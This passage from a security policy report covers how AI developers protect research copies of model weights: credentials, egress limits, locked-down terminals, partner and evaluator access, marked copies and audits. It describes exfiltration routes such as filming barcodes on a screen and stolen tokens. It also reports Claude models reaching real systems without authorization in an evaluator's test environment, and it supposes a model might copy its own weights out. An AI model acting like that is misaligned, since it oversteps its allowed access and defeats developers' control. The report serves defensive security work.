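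Ordinary remote connections can also transfer files, so remote workstations add little protection unless the developer turns file transfer off. Even then, malware on the laptop can type commands into the open session. A poisoned package can also infect the remote workstation, where the credentials now are, so researchers should install packages there from an internal collection that applies the one-day wait.

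Remote desktops are also hard to combine with the egress limits described earlier, because they stream video of the screen. At 5 megabits per second, a remote desktop would use up RAND's example quota of 1 GB a month in less than half an hour. A text connection uses far less data, so a developer with a tight cap would have to limit researchers to text and occasional charts. Researchers also lose the ability to work offline, which is a drawback for those who travel. The simplest remedy is to let them take small or openly available models with them.

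### Making stolen credentials less useful

Business Standard's *Hackers target AI supply chains as stolen tokens fuel new cyber threat* quotes the security company CloudSEK as saying that copied credentials can remain usable "for weeks or months" unless someone replaces them. Credentials that expire sooner reduce the damage. The amounts below assume a thief downloads at 1 gigabit per second.

| How long the credential works | What the thief can download |
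|---|---|
| 30 days | 324 TB, or most of the 408 TB of research copies in the earlier example |
| One working day (8 hours) | 3.6 TB, or almost two full copies of the weights |
| One hour | 450 GB, or slightly less than one four-bit copy |

A one-day credential lasts too long to protect a large model if it works from anywhere. It is better for the central store to refuse requests from outside the research network. A thief who steals a credential from a laptop then can't use it from their own server and has to work through the researcher's session, where the egress limits apply.

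Short-lived credentials also offer little protection against an automated attack. In the TanStack case, the attackers took a temporary token from the memory of a running process and immediately used it to publish their packages. Their malware also installed a program that watched for new GitHub tokens and sent those out as well. Short-lived credentials interrupt researchers' work, though the job scheduler can keep long jobs from being interrupted.

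The Tensorlake malware could wipe the victim's home folder if a stolen GitHub token was cancelled, so the security team should disconnect the machine before cancelling any tokens. Researchers should back up any notes they keep only in that folder, but given the Microsoft case, the backup should leave out keys and passwords.

Hardware security keys, the same devices that approvers touch to sign in, stop an attacker who has only a password. RAND requires them at SL2 for sensitive interactions, either every time or after a short period such as 60 seconds. Someone who returns to the weights every five minutes would touch the key 96 times in an eight-hour day and would soon do it without thinking. Malware on the laptop could then get one of those touches to approve its own request. If the developer requires touches less often, the malware can use the session between them. It makes sense to require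 a touch for each request to open or export weights, and to allow more time between touches for ordinary work.

### Blocking transfers and scanning devices

RAND wants developers at SL3 to enforce such rules with software instead of relying on staff to remember them, for example by disabling USB ports for unapproved devices. Developers can also block uploads to personal accounts. Filters that check only the destination address would probably have missed Ding, because his personal account was on Google Cloud, his employer's own service. They would also have had difficulty stopping the TanStack malware, which sent stolen data through the network of a private messaging service that companies rarely block and, if that failed, saved the data to GitHub. The filter therefore has to check which account receives the data, which makes it harder to build.

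Filters based on size catch a 2 TB model but miss an access token. Blocking ports and uploads also interferes with ordinary tasks, such as giving slides to a conference organiser or sending a log file to a supplier. People have less reason to bypass the block if the company offers its own service for sending files out and records each transfer.

The company's software on each laptop can search for weights that other controls missed, using the same methods used to check central storage, and report the results when the laptop next connects. It should also look for keys in notebooks, command histories and configuration files. Both the owner and the security team should receive the warnings and be able to cancel the key, since at xAI a warning sent only to the employee had no effect for two months. After an attack like the one in May, the search should include package caches and saved software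 environments, as Mistral AI advises, because a withdrawn package can remain there and infect another machine.

A scan will miss a copy on a USB stick in a drawer or on someone's own computer. Scanning also means looking through people's files. RAND's SL2 bans personal use of work devices, which reduces the intrusion, but only if people follow the ban. The scanning software is also a risk, because anyone who takes control of it can read everything on every laptop.

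### Dedicated locked-down terminals

The strictest option is a laptop that does little more than connect to the company's research system. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish propose this in an opinion piece prompted by the leaks of models from Meta and Mistral. The laptop would have no ports for storage devices, printers or external screens, and its very limited operating system would only identify the user and open the connection. The company could monitor how people use the laptops and lock one remotely if something looked wrong.

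Such a terminal stores no weights, so losing it means losing only the hardware. Users can't install packages on it, so they can't introduce a poisoned one that way. They would read email and browse the web on an ordinary laptop with no access to the weights.

A thief who can display any picture on the terminal can copy data with a phone camera. This is faster than reading the screen and typing, which Volkov and colleagues argue is all the terminal allows. A dense square barcode holds almost 3 KB, so a phone filming 30 of them a second captures about 90 KB a second. At that rate, copying a 150 MB adapter would take under half an hour, while the 125 GB compressed version of the large model would take 16 days of continuous filming and the full 2 TB more than eight months. The terminals therefore protect large models well but do little to protect adapters. Restricting the terminals to text would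 slow the copying considerably, but researchers would lose their charts.

The same authors suggest secure rooms as a stricter alternative, similar to RAND's isolated network. Handing in phones at the door would stop the filming. They ask whether working there would cut productivity by 20 percent, by half or by a factor of ten, but don't answer. They also don't estimate the drawbacks of the terminals, which would mostly be inconvenience. A researcher could not paste an error message into a search engine, use her favourite editing tools or carry a result to her other laptop without retyping it.

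That burden is hard to justify for a whole research department. In the earlier example, only the 48 people who open the base model's files directly would need terminals, and the 72 who only send it prompts could keep their ordinary laptops. The terminals would cost only $72,000 at an assumed $1,500 each, so the developer mainly has to decide how much slower it will let those 48 people work.

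## Copies in partner environments

A developer can lock down its own laptops and discipline its own staff, but it has much less power over a partner's machines and employees. Both leaks that RAND counted in 2024, of a Meta model and a Mistral model, began with copies the developers had given to outsiders.

In February 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to outside researchers it had approved. Someone then published the whole model, including its weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, classes this as accidental exposure because Meta had not meant to publish the model. But someone must have uploaded the files. Security training helps against carelessness, but it won't stop a recipient who thinks everyone should have the model.

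In January 2024, an anonymous account posted a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that it was a compressed, watermarked copy of an old Mistral model, leaked by an employee of a customer with early access. At four bits per weight, a model of that size takes up 35 GB and fits on a USB stick. The model's age limited the damage, but a customer testing a company's newest model could leak it in the same way.

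### Who holds weights and who only has access

| Partner | What the partner usually gets | Do the weights leave the developer's control? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | The job of running the servers that store and run the model | Partly, because the files sit on the provider's hardware even if the developer keeps the keys |
| Government laboratory | A model installed on the laboratory's own computer | Yes |
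| Customer running the model on its own machines | The model files, often compressed | Yes |
| Outside evaluator | Permission to query a model, often before its release | No, unless the developer sends the files |
| Contractor | Accounts for rating, testing or helping to train models | No, but the accounts may reach unreleased models |

Cloud providers are hard to classify because their machines must decrypt the weights to run them. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to document how its models would meet the security standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. A developer that uses a provider's hosted registry also relies on the provider's software to keep each customer's models separate.

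Among partners, evaluators matter most for the security of research copies. Hurel and colleagues note that pre-release evaluations typically use development checkpoints, and that the EU's Code of Practice commits signatories to giving evaluators versions without safeguards where appropriate. An outside evaluator may therefore work with a newer and less restricted model than any customer can buy.

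### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

The Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, has run OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network since August 2025, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). OpenAI had agreed in January 2025 to work with Microsoft to install one of its o-series reasoning models there. The laboratory planned from the start to share Venado with researchers from the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories.

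Running a model requires its weights, so OpenAI must have allowed a copy onto hardware that the laboratory operates. The classified network probably makes this copy harder for an outsider to steal than one on an ordinary company cluster. It probably also stops OpenAI from watching the logs or switching the model off remotely, so the company has to trust the laboratory's controls. That seems reasonable for o3, which OpenAI already sold to the public, but an unreleased model would need a separate decision.

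### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release. On the day of the announcement, a handful of people in a private online forum gained access without permission, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026).

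One of the unauthorized users had worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, and had permission to use those models and the software for testing them. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, which reproduces parts of the Bloomberg report, reports that the group guessed the model's online address from the format Anthropic had used for earlier models. A data breach at Mercor, an AI training company, had exposed details of that format.

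This was unauthorised use of the model, not theft of its weights. Bloomberg's source described people using Mythos for tasks such as building simple websites, and avoiding hacking prompts so that Anthropic would not notice. Anthropic said it was investigating unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It had detected no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*.

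SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the source's account, so the use of Mythos is fairly well established. The source also claimed that the group could access other unreleased Anthropic models. That would matter more for research copies, but the claim seems to rest on one anonymous person's word.

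If the contractor's account worked on Mythos as soon as its owner guessed the address, Anthropic's software was probably checking whether the person could use its models in general, not whether they could use Mythos. With a separate list of permitted users for each model, the software would have refused the request even with the correct address.

David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, said a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the roughly 40 partner companies probably had access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). Giving that many people access is a real danger, but the known route was through a contractor, not those companies. Lindner also concluded that China must already have gained access, but the only evidence he gave was the forum group's success.

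### Three levels of access for evaluators

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access. Each specifies what evaluators can do with the model and how much the developer tells them about it.

- At AL1, or black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the answers, with minimal information about the model. This might suit a minor update or a model with low risk.
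- At AL2, or grey-box access, they also get some internal values, such as token probabilities, and substantial information about the model. It might suit a significant jump in capability. Hurel and colleagues, who adopt the three levels, also include fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data here.
- At AL3, or white-box access, they can work with everything inside the model, including its activations and gradients, and they get comprehensive documentation. It might suit a step change in capability, or a case where the decision to release depends on the results.

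The EU's Code calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues believe their levels match the three standards the Code mentions: best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods.

A higher access level need not include the weights. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators can use some grey-box and white-box tools through an interface without direct access to the model's parameters, much as a developer's own researchers can. A contract that promises "AL3 access" should therefore specify whether that includes the weight files.

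Longer assessments let evaluators design better tests and repeat them, but leave the accounts open, and the model exposed, for longer. Some assessments can exceed 20 working days, while Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

Hurel and colleagues rate how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of risk. "High" means that an attack would be significantly harder without that access, "medium" that the access helps but is not the main route, and "low" that its contribution is indirect or limited. A dash marks a combination they did not rate.

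| Access to | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Harmful use | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts its purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Model internals, read | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Model internals, write | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
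| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Connected tools | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

The ratings come from three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all, funded by Google. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative, and no one has yet tested them against records of real incidents. They are most useful as a list of questions to ask about a particular partner.

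Some entries need correcting for research copies. The most misleading is the blank for reading model internals under "access that outlasts its purpose". Anyone who took over a forgotten account that can read the weights could copy the whole model, so that cell should be "high" for a developer worried about theft.

The "medium" rating for theft through computing infrastructure also looks too low for cloud providers and government laboratories, which control the servers that decrypt the weights. The rating may be right for outside evaluators, who rarely run the servers and are the only partners Hurel and colleagues considered.

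The row for queries is more reassuring. The theft it covers is mainly distillation, or training a new model on many of the original's answers. That takes time and many queries, so limiting queries per account and reviewing unusual patterns can make it much harder. Hurel and colleagues suggest both, along with a contract clause that forbids evaluators from collecting answers for distillation.

### Remote access, secure rooms, sealed machines and marked copies

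Remote access should be the default. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and partners work through restricted interfaces like those its own researchers use. The developer keeps the log, can close an account in seconds and has no copies to retrieve afterwards. But as the Mythos case shows, a partner's stolen or shared account works from anywhere unless the developer also checks the machine and the model requested. Remote access also requires a connection, which a classified laboratory may not allow.

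A secure room on the developer's premises, with an isolated network, suits the few evaluators who need to explore a model's internals freely. Charnock and colleagues list on-site review rooms, escorts and personnel screening as safeguards that other industries use routinely. But travel would take up much of a one-week evaluation, and evaluators may be unwilling to put confidential tests on the developer's machines, because a test the developer has seen could end up in the next model's training data.

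Sealed hardware is for partners who must run the model on their own premises. The developer delivers a machine that runs the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), so the partner can send prompts but can't read the files. If the machine's attestation covers the weights as well as the code, an evaluator could confirm that it tested the model the developer later released. Physical attacks are a greater worry than in the developer's data centre, because a partner could have the machine to itself for months. A developer should not yet rely on sealed hardware for a copy that needs SL4. Charnock and colleagues add that secure enclaves need all parties online at once, and that privacy-preserving tools in general must become more efficient before large computations can depend on them.

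If the partner has to have ordinary files, the developer can at least give each partner a marked copy that it can trace:

1. The developer picks a million of the model's weights and nudges each one slightly up or down, in a secret pattern that differs for every partner.
2. If a copy leaks, the developer subtracts the original weights from the leaked ones.
3. It then checks which partner's pattern the differences follow.

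Compression adds rounding errors much larger than the nudges, but these errors are unrelated to any partner's pattern and mostly cancel out over a million weights. If the developer marks *N* weights with nudges of size *δ*, and the typical rounding error is *σ*, the correct pattern scores about √*N* × *δ*/*σ* standard deviations above chance. With a million marked weights and nudges 1 percent as large as the rounding error, the score is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, which would practically never happen by chance. If two partners averaged their copies to hide the source, each partner's pattern would still score about 5. Heavy retraining could make the mark undetectable.

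A mark on a leaked copy identifies the partner it came from, but not the person responsible or whether the partner leaked it on purpose or was hacked. It also can't recover the copy. Mistral's model leaked even though it was marked. Marking every copy that is sent out makes sense because it takes little effort and may deter people who know about it, but it is not a reason to send out more copies.

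| Arrangement | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access | The developer keeps the weights and the logs, and can end access at once | One stolen account is enough to use the model |
| Secure room | Evaluators can examine everything without taking files away | Slow, and evaluators must reveal their tests |
| Sealed hardware | Works on the partner's premises, even offline | Physical attacks on current processors |
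| Marked copy | Runs on any suitable machine, and a leak is traceable | Nothing prevents the leak |

### What the contract should require

Suppose an outside evaluator needs access to T1-helpful-003, the helpful-only variant from the earlier examples, for 20 working days. Hurel and colleagues recommend assessing the evaluator's security before granting access. The contract should then cover at least four points.

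The evaluator should name every user, each of whom should have their own account and hardware security key. Adding anyone else should need the developer's approval. A clause that allows "the evaluator's staff" would let the list grow without the developer knowing.

The developer also needs logs. When an evaluator has remote access, the developer records the queries itself but needs the evaluator's record of which employee and machine used each account. If the partner holds the files, the partner's logs are the only record, and the partner could edit them. The partner's machines should therefore send their logs to the developer every day. A classified laboratory may be unable to do this, in which case the developer could ask for regular inspections by someone with the necessary clearance.

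Partners should have to report suspected breaches as well as confirmed ones, within a deadline such as 24 hours. Hurel and colleagues recommend a duty to notify but leave the deadline to the parties. They describe an August 2025 attack in which thieves stole access tokens for a chatbot made by Salesloft, then used them to take data from the chatbot's customers. A developer that hears about such a theft quickly can cancel the tokens before anyone uses them. The duty should extend to the partner's suppliers and cover leaks of small technical details, since the Mythos group relied on a naming format that had leaked from another company.

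Finally, the developer needs to verify that the partner's access has ended. Accounts should expire automatically on the last day, and the developer can confirm this by trying to sign in with each one. It should also look for dormant accounts from earlier projects. With sealed hardware, the developer can take the machine back or destroy the key. If the partner held ordinary files, a certificate of deletion can't prove that no copies remain, because the partner could have made another copy on the first day. This is a strong reason to avoid sending files at all.

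Evaluators need protection too. A developer could use a minor security breach as an excuse to end an evaluation that was going badly for it. The contract should specify who may suspend access and for what reasons, and guarantee that evaluators get back any lost time once the problem is fixed. Hurel and colleagues also suggest a safe harbour, a promise not to take action against people for research done in good faith.

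### Whether outside scrutiny is worth the exposure

Outside evaluators may find dangers that the developer has missed, and governments and customers have more reason to believe an independent result. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability, because a model that refuses or underperforms in a black-box test may still have that ability. More context and time can also help evaluators avoid overstating a danger.

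Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest evaluator could use the same access to a helpful-only model for a cyberattack, or carry knowledge from one developer to another. They consider leaks unlikely and think existing safeguards can probably control these risks. That judgement is plausible for short projects with a few named people, but the evidence for it comes mostly from other industries, where auditors rarely handle something as easy to copy and as dangerous as a frontier model.

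The earlier reader-list example, in which 48 employees meant a 21 percent yearly chance of compromise, gives a rough idea of the added risk of theft. At the same assumed risk per person, letting six people at an evaluator read the files all year would raise that chance to 24 percent, or to 26 percent if the evaluator's weaker security doubled the risk for each of them. The chance would barely change if the six worked only through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. Giving the files to a customer with 40 staff who could open them would raise the chance to 36 percent, even at the original risk per person.

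A model running in a partner's environment can cause harm even if nobody steals it. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces them to a misconfiguration in the test environment of Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The misconfiguration let models that were deliberately running without cyber safeguards reach the internet. Anthropic found the incidents after reviewing 141,006 test runs. That is about one for every 47,000 runs, but a single run can do serious damage if the model is a capable hacker.

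ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic planned new rules for outside testers, along with changes to containment and monitoring. These rules should require the evaluator to show, before the first run, that its test environment can't reach the internet unless the test needs it to. They should also require the evaluator to keep the weights out of that environment, so that a model that breaks out can't take a copy of itself from there.

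For most evaluations, a developer can give outsiders deep access without giving them the files. Refusing deep access altogether would cut the risk further, but then nobody outside the company could check its most capable unreleased models. Two cases remain difficult. Open-ended studies of a model's internals justify the inconvenience of a secure room. Partners that can't connect to the developer's servers, such as Los Alamos, need their own copy, but they should get only the one model they need, with a mark and an agreed end date, and never the whole directory of checkpoints.

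## Checking that the controls work

A developer can have a written policy for every control described so far and still keep a 2 TB checkpoint on a disk that anyone in the company can read. The policy is evidence of what the company intended. To learn what would happen if somebody tried to take a copy, an auditor or board member has to have someone try it with a harmless file.

### RAND's 262 controls for SL3

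The most detailed benchmark is the set of 262 controls for SL3 that RAND published on August 25, 2026. Each control is a single requirement, such as disabling the accounts of people who leave. The controls address 31 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, that RAND considers highly feasible for criminal groups and insiders. RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains for federal computer systems.

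RAND expects that a developer can introduce the controls gradually over six to twelve months, or five to ten a week. A developer that started from nothing on the day of publication would finish between late February and late August 2027. Until then, an auditor should ask for a dated plan as well as results.

Using an existing catalogue helps because many auditors already know how to test against it. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends NIST's standards for "proprietary or unreleased" weights, a category that includes research copies. NIST is also adapting the catalogue to AI systems. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and took comments on an outline for fine-tuned predictive AI until February 2026, ahead of a first public draft.

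These controls in the NIST catalogue are most relevant to research copies. RAND adapted the catalogue, so an auditor grading a company against SL3 should use RAND's wording.

| Control in the NIST catalogue | What it requires | What to ask about research copies |
|---|---|---|
| CM-12, information location | Document where sensitive information is and who can reach it | Does the list include caches, converted copies and backups? |
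| AC-2, account management | Review accounts and disable those nobody needs | Which accounts can read the weights, including accounts for programs? |
| AC-3(2), dual authorisation | Require two people for chosen actions | Who approved the last full copy? |
| AU-6, review of audit records | Look through logs at set intervals for unusual activity | Who checked last week's reads, and what did they find? |
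| MP-7, media use | Restrict or ban chosen types of storage device | Does an ordinary USB stick work on a researcher's laptop? |
| SC-7(10), preventing exfiltration | Stop data from leaving, and test this at set intervals | Did the last test start inside the research network? |
| CA-8, penetration testing | Simulate attacks at set intervals | Did the testers start with a researcher's account? |

NIST lets each organisation fill in many details of its controls, including how often to carry them out. A company can meet the wording by writing "once a year", so an auditor should read the chosen values before looking at any results.

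The total can also mislead, because a developer that meets 240 of the 262 controls (92 percent) could be missing 22 that all concern research storage. It makes sense to record, for each control, separate results for production and research systems.

### Tests with pass marks

The pass marks below are suggestions for copies graded SL3, using the numbers from the running example.

| Test | What the auditor does | Pass mark |
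|---|---|---|
| Planted copies | Hides 20 fake models in research storage | Staff find at least 18 within seven days |
| Last month's readers | Picks a checkpoint and asks who read it | A complete answer within one working day, naming people |
| Copy to a laptop | Asks a researcher to move two harmless files to her laptop | Neither file arrives, and the security team contacts her within an hour |
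| Reader list | Compares everyone who can open the weights with current staff and projects | Nobody without a current task, and each of the last ten leavers lost access within a day |
| Outgoing data | Sends 50 GB of random numbers from the research cluster to an outside machine | No more arrives than the egress limit allows, and the security team calls within an hour |

An auditor can test the search for stray copies by planting fake models, which should contain random numbers in matrices with the same dimensions as the real ones. A search program that checks file formats should flag them, and nothing is lost if one is stolen. The auditor should rename some, split others into pieces, make a few as small as an adapter, and keep a list of hashes so that every fake can be removed afterwards.

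A single planted file is a poor test, because a search that finds only 70 percent of copies would still pass 70 percent of the time. With 20 files and a pass mark of 18, the same search would pass less than 4 percent of the time, while a search that finds 97 percent, like the one in the earlier example, would pass about 98 percent of the time. The deadline also matters, because a company that searches once a month will leave a carelessly made copy in place for 15 days on average.

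To test access logging, the auditor should pick a checkpoint from the disk and ask the company to list everyone who read it in the last month. Picking from the registry would test only copies the company already knows about. Before asking, the auditor should have a cooperating researcher read the checkpoint five times at recorded times, at least once through a shared evaluation job. All five reads should appear in the list under the researcher's name. Without these planted reads, the auditor couldn't tell whether an empty list meant that nobody had opened the checkpoint or that its log was broken.

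One test is to try copying files to a laptop. It should include a 20 GB file and a 150 MB file, because a filter based on size may stop the first and miss the second. A working researcher with written permission should run the test, since she knows the shortcuts her colleagues use. A member of the security team would probably try only the routes listed in the rules.

Checking the reader list is the easiest test and needs no deception. The auditor compares the personnel department's list with the permissions in the storage system and the key service, not those in the registry, which may be out of date. With 48 people and 14 programs, this should take an afternoon, and software could repeat it every night.

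As few people as possible should know about the other tests in advance, or staff will tidy up before they are tested. One of those people should be a senior person outside the tested teams who can step in if a planted file sets off a real emergency response. The same programme should include the fake approval requests described earlier.

A board member without technical training can ask when a test last failed and what changed afterwards. If no test has failed for a year, the tests are probably too easy. The answer should include a second test, because a fix may not work in practice. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* lists unverified fixes as a common problem. It describes a company-wide "code red" in which security, product and research staff worked through hundreds of systems. It also says that each fix is independently retested after it goes live. OpenAI was checking its own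 work, so "independently" may only mean that a different team or program ran the test.

An insider's confidence in the controls is weak evidence unless they have been tested. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in *The Defender’s Window* that the Hugging Face incident showed OpenAI had underestimated its models' hacking abilities.

### Two break-ins that outsiders reported

Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI in July 2026 began with a flaw in Discourse, the outside software that runs OpenAI's public forum. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI* reports that Hacktron's researchers found the flaw on July 23 and asked a version of Claude Opus 4.8, available to vetted security specialists, to write an attack. That attempt failed. Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day the new model had written an attack that worked. It let the researchers take forum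 users' sign-in tokens, which also worked on ChatGPT. Some of the tokens belonged to OpenAI employees.

The researchers used one employee's account with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to reach the company's shared code repository. The whole process took less than 72 hours (Plumb, 2026, *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*). They proposed one harmless change to a documentation file and stopped. Hacktron pointed out that employees can also connect Slack and email to these accounts, so in theory the researchers could have gone much further.

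The researchers said they had not read OpenAI's source code. OpenAI's own review differed slightly, finding "limited reads" of code changes and of information about private repositories. People who know OpenAI's systems support its statement that the repository does not hold model weights. OpenAI appears to have learned of the intrusion from the researchers. It fixed the problem within 14 hours of their report and paid them $6,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*. Hacktron now says on its website, above Jaiswal's *Breaking into PostHog*, that OpenAI is partnering with it to look for more flaws.

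Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US government's DOGE cost-cutting office, reported a break-in at Anthropic in October. Its researchers tried for several days to get in directly and failed. They then used AI agents, which found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages. Inc. Russia, summarising a Washington Post report, says some of those messages discussed Anthropic's most advanced models.

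Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said it had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off the access the same day. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the rules of Anthropic's testing programme by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

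Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software better. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили захист за 12 годин*, a developer who resigned from Anthropic in September had publicly criticised the company for discussing critical work on ordinary messaging services such as Slack.

Neither intruder reached weights, but this is only weak evidence that the weights were safe. Hacktron stopped before finding out how far it could go. Anthropic's case is somewhat stronger because it noticed part of the intrusion itself, although it relies on its own logs for the part it says Cathedral did not disclose.

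Both break-ins reached the kinds of places that hold research know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list code, documents and conversations among these places. Messages about an unreleased model may also mention where its checkpoints are stored, much as a leaked naming format helped outsiders find Mythos Preview.

Neither incident tested a research cluster, and the public evidence about research clusters comes mostly from staff. The Reuters investigation carried by NDTV cites three people who said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, including the sandboxes where researchers stress-test new models. Employees often modified these tools, and the company did not always test the changes for security problems. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly. The planted-copy and outgoing-data tests would be good ways to check whether the reviews have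 helped.

### Published estimates of the companies' levels

In Thiergart's own assessment from May 2025, most frontier developers were just finishing SL2, though she allowed that a few had begun adopting SL4 measures. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts most of them at SL2 to SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* gave a higher estimate in 2026, broadly SL3.

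The higher estimate might reflect a year of progress or a more generous judge. The commentary is not based on an inspection, and its estimate fits poorly with the lapses at Anthropic that it lists. In March 2026 a wrongly configured publishing system revealed Mythos Preview before the company meant to announce it, and later that month Anthropic accidentally exposed Claude Code's source code. The commentary says these incidents show a low baseline of security. The estimate and this judgement could both be right if Anthropic protects its weights much better than everything else, but outsiders have little evidence of whether it does.

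SL3 is also a generous grade for any company that excludes threats from its own trusted staff, as Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does. An outsider could grade such a company too high even if it describes its protection honestly.

None of these estimates separates research systems from production, so readers can learn almost nothing from them about the copies in a project directory. A developer could give outsiders firmer evidence by having an assessor count how many of RAND's 262 controls it meets in each environment, then publishing both totals. The totals would reveal less to an attacker than a list of the controls the developer fails.

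### What outside audits cover

Most outside checks so far have looked at how models behave. In August 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) reported on a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which neither side had to reveal its secrets to the other. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), both parties approved the code before the encrypted weights and AVERI's encrypted test questions went into a secure enclave on Google's side. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. This is good evidence that an outsider can test a closed model without receiving its weights, but it doesn't show how many other copies of the model Google holds or who can read them.

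The US government's arrangement for examining models is tied to their release. An order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 calls for developers to let the government examine certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). The arrangement is voluntary, and a classified test of hacking ability determines which models it covers. A rejected fine-tune or an old checkpoint never approaches release, so the government would have no occasion to ask about it.

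Two newer promises could extend outside checks to developers' research systems. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators working inside a developer are better placed to see its research systems than visitors who test a finished product. Whether they see them depends on whether their remit includes security as well as the models' behaviour.

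On September 29, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes report that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Those terms allow an audit of research clusters but don't guarantee one, so a company could ask its auditor to examine only the systems that serve customers. The accord is also voluntary and legally unenforceable.

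An audit's scope should name every system that stores weights or can decrypt them, including evaluation servers, caches, backups and partners' machines. The auditor should choose the samples and be free to speak to researchers without their managers present. Because the company pays the auditor, the report should go to the board committee before the executives responsible for security can edit it.

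### Lessons from nuclear, chemical and health regulation

Other dangerous industries have had to solve the same problem. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, RAND, 2025) compared seven American security regimes in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that an effective regime needs a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties or rewards that make compliance worthwhile. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and more gaps remained.

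RAND's 262 controls are a good candidate for the security requirements on AI developers, but no developer has to adopt them. The White House accord adds some verification but no legal penalty. California's SB 53 has fines, but it enforces whatever security plan a company wrote for itself.

Mitch and colleagues describe four ways forward and rate each by their own judgement.

| Approach | How someone would check | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
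|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | Audits, inspections, government penetration tests, protected whistleblowers | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation to sell to the US government | Periodic outside audits, regular scans for software flaws | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Periodic outside audits, regular scans for software flaws | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
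| Self-regulation with government help | No formal check | Low | Low | None imposed |

Of the four options, Mitch and colleagues expect only government enforcement to defend against states. It is also the only one in which the government would use simulated attacks to check compliance. Under self-regulation, the government could offer companies such attacks as help, but nobody would use the results to enforce a standard. Strict government rules could, however, slow research, shut out smaller firms and weaken American companies against foreign rivals. Certification might win more sincere cooperation because the companies would help write the rules, but they would also have a reason to write easy ones. Mitch and colleagues say the choice depends on how dangerous policymakers think frontier AI could become.

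Both the government-enforced approach and industry certification would begin with developers registering their models and assessing themselves. Under a loosely worded rule, a developer could comply with a single entry for "T1" and leave out all 205 research copies. The registration form would have to require an entry for every fine-tune and helpful-only variant that needs SL3 or higher, and the number of stored checkpoints. An inspector could then plant files and compare lists as the company's own auditor does. None of the tests above requires reading weights, so inspections need not add anyone to the reader list.
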